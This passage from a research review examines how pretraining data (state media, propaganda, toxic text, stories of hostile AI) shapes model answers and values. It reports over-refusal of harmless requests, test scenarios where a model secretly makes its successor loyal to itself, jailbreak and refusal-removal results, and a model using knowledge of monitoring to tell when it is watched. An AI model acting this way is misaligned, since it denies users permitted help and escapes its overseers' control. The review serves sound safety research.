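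To test the effect on a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three versions, each on a different kind of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from the state-controlled press, with similar topics, years and lengths
- web pages from CulturaX with similar lengths but without state-coordinated text

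They then trained every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 Chinese-language questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had only the instruction training. If the extra text had no effect, each version's answers would be more favourable than the Llama 2 model's about half the time.

After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model's answers were more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less strongly. After 64,000 examples, the version trained on ordinary web pages answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, as the original model did. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

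The comparison with unscripted articles makes this a stronger test, because it shows that Chinese news coverage in general does not explain the whole effect. But the two sets are matched loosely, using topic categories as broad as "business and finance", so the articles may still cover different events.

The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing shares many tokens with simplified Chinese. It also appeared in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Translating the instructions into Chinese weakened the effect.

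The effect may not be as large in commercial models. The scripted news came last in Llama 2's pretraining, and Waight and colleagues point out that later text probably has more influence. A developer who trains on a whole crawl would mix such articles with trillions of other tokens.

GPT-4o judged how favourable the answers were, so the experiment measured neither truthfulness nor honesty. The weaker effect in English could mean that the model learned what Chinese text tends to say about China without representing those claims as true. It could also mean that the model stores some knowledge separately for each language. The answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

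### Signs in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs that it included state-coordinated media. They gave five models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of such media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state phrases were also harder to guess, since only 6% of their openings had a single continuation in the data, compared with 44% for the other phrases. The models had therefore probably seen the state text in training.

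The team then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language the question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

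A larger test used language models as judges:

| Model | Pairs in which the answer to the Chinese question favoured China more |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's larger model showed the larger gap. Claude Opus judged the two Claude models and GPT-4o judged the other two, so comparisons between the companies are less reliable. The gap also appeared with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

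The team tested whether this also happens outside China by asking four models about 37 countries, in English and in each country's national language. Each country is home to at least 70% of that language's speakers. In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. In countries with the most press freedom, the difference disappeared or slightly reversed. The pattern did not appear when the team asked about China and the United States in the same languages, so it does not simply reflect a friendlier tone in some languages.

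The team has since repeated several of these tests on newer models, with similar results. Every newer model gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. The newer models also completed many more of the 20-word phrases, but they completed many more ordinary web phrases too, so the increase is not evidence that state media make up a larger part of their training data.

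Repeated web text is only one way for a government's views to reach a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions. The developer's choices and Chinese regulation could explain much of that gap.

### Is it the copying or the content?

Waight and colleagues removed duplicates from both the scripted and the unscripted articles before they trained Llama 2, so exact copies are unlikely to explain why scripted news had the stronger effect. Slightly altered versions of one script may have remained, and the official phrases that scripted articles share would have remained too. The team suspects that consistent phrasing makes scripted articles easier for a model to learn, but did not test this.

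A direct test would train three models on the same amount of text. One would train on many scripted articles once each, another on a few articles many times, and a third on the same claims in different words. In experiments on invented biographies, Wei and colleagues found that varied wording can make facts easier for a model to retrieve. If the same is true of political claims, a thousand articles that each word a claim differently would change a model's answers more than a thousand copies of one article.

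Another weakness of the comparisons between languages is that Chinese writing about China may be more favourable than English writing for reasons unrelated to scripts. Governments that control the press also censor criticism, so the 37-country pattern would look much the same whether models were learning from what state media repeat or from the absence of criticism. Waight and colleagues regard both repetition and censorship as parts of state control and argue that such control best explains the six studies taken together, though no single study is decisive.

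### State media from 136 countries

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, from October 2026, measures how much state media the FineWeb datasets contain. A search for the web addresses of known outlets found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Deduplication across crawls would leave 58 million, so about half are repeats. The outlets range from editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, to government-controlled ones.

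State media are a tiny part of the English data, at 0.2% to 0.6% of each crawl. In some smaller languages they supply much more:

| Language | Pages from state media | Part of these from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |

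The share for Chinese is 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The use of different datasets may explain part of the gap, but the gap also fits the finding that most state-coordinated text appears on third-party websites, where a search by web address misses it.

Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, based on the outlets' 2025 classification. With the 2022 classification, it rose from 33% to 82%. The share jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and again in 2024, when the number from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level, probably because many publishers had started to block crawlers. A claim can therefore become more dominant in training data without anyone repeating it more often, if the outlets that dispute it block crawlers.

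### Filtering out propaganda

The Latvian company Tilde tried to remove such material before training a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report that they blocked websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, including outlets under EU sanctions, and describe compliance with those sanctions as a legal obligation.

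They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 groups by vocabulary. They then deleted the groups with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Their main reason is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to investigations they cite, its apparent aim was to get into AI training data rather than to reach human readers. They also cite an audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses. The audit measured truthfulness, but it does not show that training caused the errors, because a chatbot that searches the web may find such an article while answering.

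If Russian state text spreads the way Chinese state text does, a list of blocked websites would miss most of it. The topic filter can catch copies on other sites, but it also removes Russian writing that criticizes the war and harmless pages about history or gay people. Bergmanis and colleagues tested their model on grammar, reading comprehension, exam questions and translation. None of these tests would show whether the filter changed the model's answers about politics or left it with too little information about the deleted subjects.

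### What happens when sources disagree?

The training loss gives a simple prediction for conflicting claims. Suppose *a* pages complete a sentence with one claim and *b* pages complete it with another, and nothing else in the text tells the model which to expect. If the model gives the first claim a probability of *p*, its total loss on these pages is:

L = −a log p − b log(1 − p)

If a pages make one claim and b pages make a competing one, the loss is lowest when the model gives the first claim a probability of *p* = a/(a + b), which is its share of the pages, whether or not the claim is true. With 60 pages against 40, a model that samples its answers would give the majority claim 60% of the time, while one that always picks the most probable answer would give it every time.

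Real disputes can be much more lopsided. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* compares 215,984 English articles from Russian government-controlled outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, and the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. If each article made its side's claim once and the training data contained no other text on the subject, the formula would give the Russian version a probability of about 98%. The formula only counts claims, so it doesn't predict what a trained model will output. Real training data would also include encyclopedias, private newspapers and other pages, and the model would have clues such as writing style.

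In the same paper, researchers directly tested how models handle conflicting claims when answering questions, rather than during training. They asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and supplied related articles with each question. They measured how often the English answers agreed with Wikipedia and how consistent the answers were across languages. Agreement with Wikipedia is a rough measure of truthfulness, since Wikipedia's view of a disputed border may itself be contested.

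Articles from Wikipedia raised this agreement in seven of eight comparisons. Articles from state media lowered it in eight of 16 and raised it in two. When the models were given only state media from the country whose language the question used, their answers diverged more between languages. They diverged most when the articles were in English, which governments mostly aim at foreign readers.

When the articles came from all the countries claiming a territory, the models' answers became more consistent but agreed least with Wikipedia. Even with articles from every side, the models did not reliably resolve the competing claims. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may handle such articles better.

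### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

A model can give some sources more weight than others only if it can distinguish them. Many datasets store a page's address separately from its text, and extractors often remove the site name too, so the training text may include a claim without any sign of who made it. If the name is kept, the model can learn a different prediction for each site.

In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested the effect of such labels in the knowledge capacity part of their *Physics of Language Models* series. They trained small models on biographies of invented people and measured how much the models could store. In one experiment, seven eighths of the training text was junk, consisting of other biographies that hardly ever recurred. Models that saw each useful biography 100 times stored only about a twentieth as much as without the junk. When every useful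 biography began with the same label, standing in for a site name, they stored about half as much as without the junk.

The models had no explicit instruction that the label marked useful text, but they could learn this because the labelled biographies recurred, which made them worth memorizing. Even without labels, junk made up of a few biographies repeated very often did little harm. This agrees with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that a tiny pool of heavily repeated text does less damage than a larger pool.

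Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested the idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put the site's address in front of each page for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest, so that the finished model would also work without addresses. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the benchmark scores of an ordinary one with a third less data. Scrambled addresses worked about as well as real ones, which suggests that the model benefits from information about which pages come from the same site and does not need to recognize the site's name.

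Neither experiment tested whether a model is more likely to adopt true claims than false ones. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much models stored, and the biographies they used had no true version. A label that helps a model identify text worth memorizing could work just as well for false stories repeated across a network of sites.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closer to testing trust in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2024). They trained models on statements that linked made-up names to famous people, and gave each statement one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and statements with the second did not. When the models later trained on new statements, they made more use of those with the first tag, in effect treating it as the mark of a more reliable source.

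The models treated a source as reliable when it agreed with the rest of their training text. On the web, this would help them discount a site that often contradicts well-documented facts. It could fail when most of the text on a topic repeats a false claim, because sources that repeat the claim would look reliable and accurate sources that dispute it would not.

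## Do filters change the values a model shows?

Filters can change how a model answers questions about AI, ethics and politics, but the evidence is limited and comes from fairly small models. In the two most detailed experiments, adding examples of good conduct to the training text changed the answers much more than removing harmful text did.

These studies treat values as behaviour that researchers can count: which option a model picks in an invented scenario, which political statements it agrees with, how much toxic text it writes, or which requests it refuses. None of these measures shows that a model has settled convictions. When Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) gave models moral questions with four possible answers in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the models picked whichever answer came first about 95% of the time. To detect any preference, the team had to show each question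 in four different orders and add up the probabilities that the model gave to each answer.

The models' refusals were also easy to weaken. After post-training, the models complied with about 2% of plainly harmful requests. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised that rate to 20–60%, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry training kept it at about 2%.

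### Filtering toxic text

Toxicity filters remove pages that a classifier rates as insulting, threatening, profane or sexually explicit. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran an early test of their effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and The Pile that differed in age, sources and filtering. They scored each page's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a tool trained on people's ratings of online comments. They tried cutoffs from 0.95, which removes only the most toxic pages, down to 0.3.

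Models trained without toxic pages produced less toxic text but did worse on other tasks. Quality filtering raised both task scores and toxic output. A likely reason is that pages with high toxicity scores also tended to have high quality scores. Books, for example, were the most toxic source in The Pile but also contained high-quality text.

Toxicity filtering also removes examples that could help a model learn to recognize abuse, which websites need for moderating comments. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that writes less toxic text and one that is better at detecting it. Longpre and colleagues found that the reverse filter, which removes the least toxic pages, helped with some tasks. They recommend choosing a filter to suit the task.

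These experiments did not include post-training. Li and colleagues (2025) argue that some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct during post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) summarize the reasoning in *Alignment Pretraining*: a model that has seen toxic text learns to represent it internally, which gives post-training a clearer target. If so, a strict filter could make the base model less toxic but the finished assistant harder to correct.

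### What happens when text about AI is removed?

Tice and colleagues studied a narrower kind of text, the web's many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might learn that AI systems act this way, and then do the same when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. The team calls this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means pursuing goals the developers did not intend.

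To test the idea, the team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, then on 50 billion tokens of more selectively chosen text. For the filtered version, they removed pages using a blocklist of words. Some terms were enough on their own to exclude a page, such as "OpenAI", "transformer" or "HAL 9000", the murderous computer in a science-fiction film. Others excluded a page only in combination, such as "robot" with "dangerous". The blocklist removed 9.3% of the main pretraining text, which the team replaced by repeating other pages.

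The team made the blocklist broad because they wanted it to catch all 230 examples of hostile AI or similar beings in a hand-labelled test set, even if it also removed harmless pages. For example, it removed a podcast transcript that discussed conflict with another human-like species and advertised a networking course. It also removed neutral and technical writing about AI, so the experiment cannot show how much of its effect came from removing negative stories.

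For other versions, the team left the web text unchanged and added machine-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries. These documents showed AI systems facing difficult choices, which they made well in one version and badly in another. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the model has to design its own successor, and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The team had generated thousands of training documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, but none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option.

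| Training text | Base model, scenarios with matching documents | Base model, other scenarios | After post-training, scenarios with matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Text about AI removed, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 16% |

Filtering alone lowered the base model's rate by 14 points, and adding good examples lowered it by 36. Once the training text included good examples, filtering made little difference. It lowered the base model's rate from 9% to 4%, but after post-training the filtered model did slightly worse, at 16% compared with 13%. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, it did slightly better, at 7% compared with 9%. Tice and colleagues conclude that the small benefit does not justify the effort of filtering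 or the risk of losing useful text.

Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% does not show a strong tendency to misbehave. The order of the two options also influenced this model more than the others. The team asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Part of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models could therefore come from how consistently they answered rather than from what they had read about AI.

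Bad examples made the base model slightly worse, but surprisingly, after post-training that model chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues note that this fits Li and colleagues' argument that earlier exposure makes bad behaviour easier to correct. But the improvement appeared only when the bad examples were spread over all of pretraining. When the team added them only near the end, the post-trained models chose the misaligned option about 45% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model.

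The good examples closely resembled the test, which may explain much of their effect. They also helped with the scenarios that had no matching documents, but those scenarios came from textbooks on AI safety and covered similar dilemmas. Fiction with kind and loyal AI characters helped much less. The team could do only one pretraining run per version, so it could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

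Good examples in the pretraining text also failed to protect models from harmful fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned four of its models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless extreme sports advice. All four then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and no version of the pretraining text made the models consistently more resistant.

### Does removing harmful pages make models less safe?

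Minder and colleagues also compared filtering with adding text, but they filtered pages for any kind of harmful content. They first reported, in preliminary results, that models trained on the filtered text were slightly less safe than models trained on the unfiltered text. The difference was within the margin of error, and they later said only that filtering had brought no clear benefit. The claim that filtering made models less safe does not appear in their full paper, from August 2026.

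The two projects differ in several ways that could explain why one found a benefit from filtering and the other did not.

| | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text filtered out | Pages about AI, 9.3% of the main pretraining text | Pages rated harmful, 5.5% of the text |
| What replaced it | Repeats of other pages | Nothing |
| Model sizes | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.7 billion and 3 billion |
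| Main tests | Choices in scenarios about AI | Resistance to harmful requests, moral questions, AI dilemmas |

The filters removed different text, so their results do not contradict each other. A filter for violence or hate speech would leave most essays about AI in place, so there is little reason to expect it to change a model's choices in scenarios about AI.

The safety tests also differed. The claim that filtering made models less safe came from testing them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. A model could become worse at resisting such prompts and still make better choices in AI scenarios.

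In the full paper's tests of the smaller models, jailbreaks succeeded on average between 13.9% and 19.4% of the time across five versions of the pretraining text, including the filtered and unfiltered ones. Filtering therefore can't have raised or lowered the rate by more than 5.5 percentage points. Post-training had a much larger effect, with jailbreaks succeeding between 35.1% and 43.7% of the time when Minder and colleagues replaced their own post-training answers with the original answers to the same prompts.

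The smaller filtered model answered 30% of the moral questions correctly, compared with 26% for the unfiltered one. Random guessing would give 25%, so neither had learned much.

The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. Its classifier, from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), rates pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful), and the filter covered every page rated 3 or higher. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rate 975 of the pages scored 5. It gave the same score to only 2.7% of them and rated 61% harmless. The classifier's typical mistakes included search engine spam, lists of keywords for pirated files, chemical safety sheets, and domain ownership records. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the effects of removing only harmful text.

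Minder and colleagues kept these pages in the training batches but did not train the model to predict their words. This kept the order of the remaining text the same in every version, which makes the comparison cleaner. But the filtered model learned from 5.5% less text, whereas Tice and colleagues made up for the text they filtered out.

### Comments on harmful pages

Minder and colleagues mainly aimed to test an alternative to filtering. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the training documents, assessing each against a list of 35 principles that the team calls a constitution. Half of the selected text came from pages rated harmful and half from a random sample of other pages. The comments average 53 tokens and add 0.55% to the training text.

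In the larger models, comments spread throughout pretraining raised the score on the moral questions from 55.2% to 66.7% and cut the share of risky choices in dilemmas about AI by 18 points. The smaller models improved by only 2 points on those dilemmas, so testing only the smaller models would have missed most of the effect. The larger models had also trained on five times as much text, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

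The comments worked less well if the model did not also learn from the harmful pages. In another version of the smaller model, the team trained on the comments but not on the words of the harmful pages around them. On the moral questions, this version scored close to a model trained without comments, although it resisted jailbreaks slightly better. This fits the idea that a model benefits from learning harmful text together with a judgement of it. But the smaller models all scored low, and each version was trained only once.

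Counting refusals alone can make a model look safe even when it is less useful. Maini and colleagues trained SafeLM on filtered data, rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals. It resisted jailbreaks better than the small models with comments, but it also refused 33.2% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for those models. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17.3% of these requests, but jailbreaks succeeded more often.

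### Political positions

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models' political positions match their training text. They randomly sampled English documents from the training data of three open model families and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label included documents with no political content.

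| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning per right-leaning document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile, deduplicated | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci, example answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Dolci, answer comparisons | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

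Left-leaning documents were more common than right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the imbalance was largest in post-training. On a test set of American news articles, the labeling method found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it may underestimate the share of left-leaning text.

The team then looked at eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, it counted the documents in favour of a policy, *S*, and those against it, *O*, and calculated the dataset's position:

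position = (S − O) / (S + O)

With 70 documents in favour and 30 against, the position is 0.4. The researchers measured the models' positions by asking them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They asked each question 2,160 times in varied wording, because small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer.

The models' positions correlated with those in their training text, at 0.88 on average. For the Olmo 3 base model and its main pretraining data, the correlation was 0.92. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and could be due to chance.

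These correlations do not show that the text caused the models' positions. Each is based on only eight issues, and the positions of the pretraining datasets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a dataset it was not trained on almost as well as its own. Experiments that change the text, such as Waight and colleagues' training on Chinese state news, give stronger evidence of cause, but they do not test ordinary filters.

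Ceron and colleagues suggest that filtering has little effect on a dataset's overall political direction. The datasets leaned the same way on all eight issues, although their makers had collected and cleaned them differently. On foreign and economic policy, however, the less heavily curated datasets, RefinedWeb and The Pile, differed from Olmo 3's data in how strongly they leaned.

However, this comparison covers finished datasets that differ in their sources as well as their filters, so a difference in sources could hide a shift in political balance caused by a filter. To measure the effect of filtering, researchers would need to label the same crawl before and after each filtering step, then train a model on each version.

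### Is filtering dangerous knowledge different?

Some developers filter pretraining text so that a model doesn't learn dangerous skills. Two examples from 2025 are *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, and work at Anthropic by Chen and colleagues on text about weapons of mass destruction. Tice and colleagues cite both as evidence that careful filtering can keep a model from learning chosen technical subjects.

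Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data differs from changing a model's values. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain it is safe only as long as it keeps refusing, while a model that never learned the method cannot explain it even if a jailbreak stops it from refusing. But the model without that knowledge might still deceive its users or resist being shut down.

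A model can also lose much of its ability to refuse but very little of its general knowledge or skill. Minder and colleagues removed a single pattern of internal activity linked to refusing, which made all their models vulnerable to jailbreaks but changed the average score on general tests by at most three points.

A filter meant to shape a model's values can also remove knowledge the model needs to behave well. On a personality test, the base model that Tice and colleagues trained without text about AI scored higher for traits such as narcissism than the one trained on unfiltered data. Its answers were closer to random, probably because it was trained on so little text about how an AI system should act, and the team does not think it had learned a worse character. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on this test.

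Filtering for knowledge and filtering for conduct can also overlap. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might want to remove detailed descriptions of how they monitor a model's reasoning, since a model could use them to work out when someone is watching. Such a filter would remove knowledge to make bad conduct harder to hide.

### Do templates and copies affect values?

These experiments provide little evidence about templates and duplicates, because they filter pages by subject or tone. A blocklist for AI terms keeps a thousand copies of a cookie notice but removes a well-written article about robots. A toxicity filter removes an angry essay even if the essay appears only once.

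Minder and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether templated pages affect the values a model shows, though only by accident. Their classifier flagged a lot of search-engine spam and records of web address ownership, which are typical templated pages, so the filtered model learned from less of both this junk and harmful text. The model showed no clear gain in safety, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of removing the two kinds of text.

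Duplicates did not vary between the versions either, because Minder and colleagues took their text from Olmo 3's data and kept its deliberate repeats of good pages in every version. A copied page could in theory affect a model's values as well as its knowledge, since each copy adds to the training loss. Testing this would require training two models on the same pages, one with the copies and one without, and asking both the same questions about conduct.
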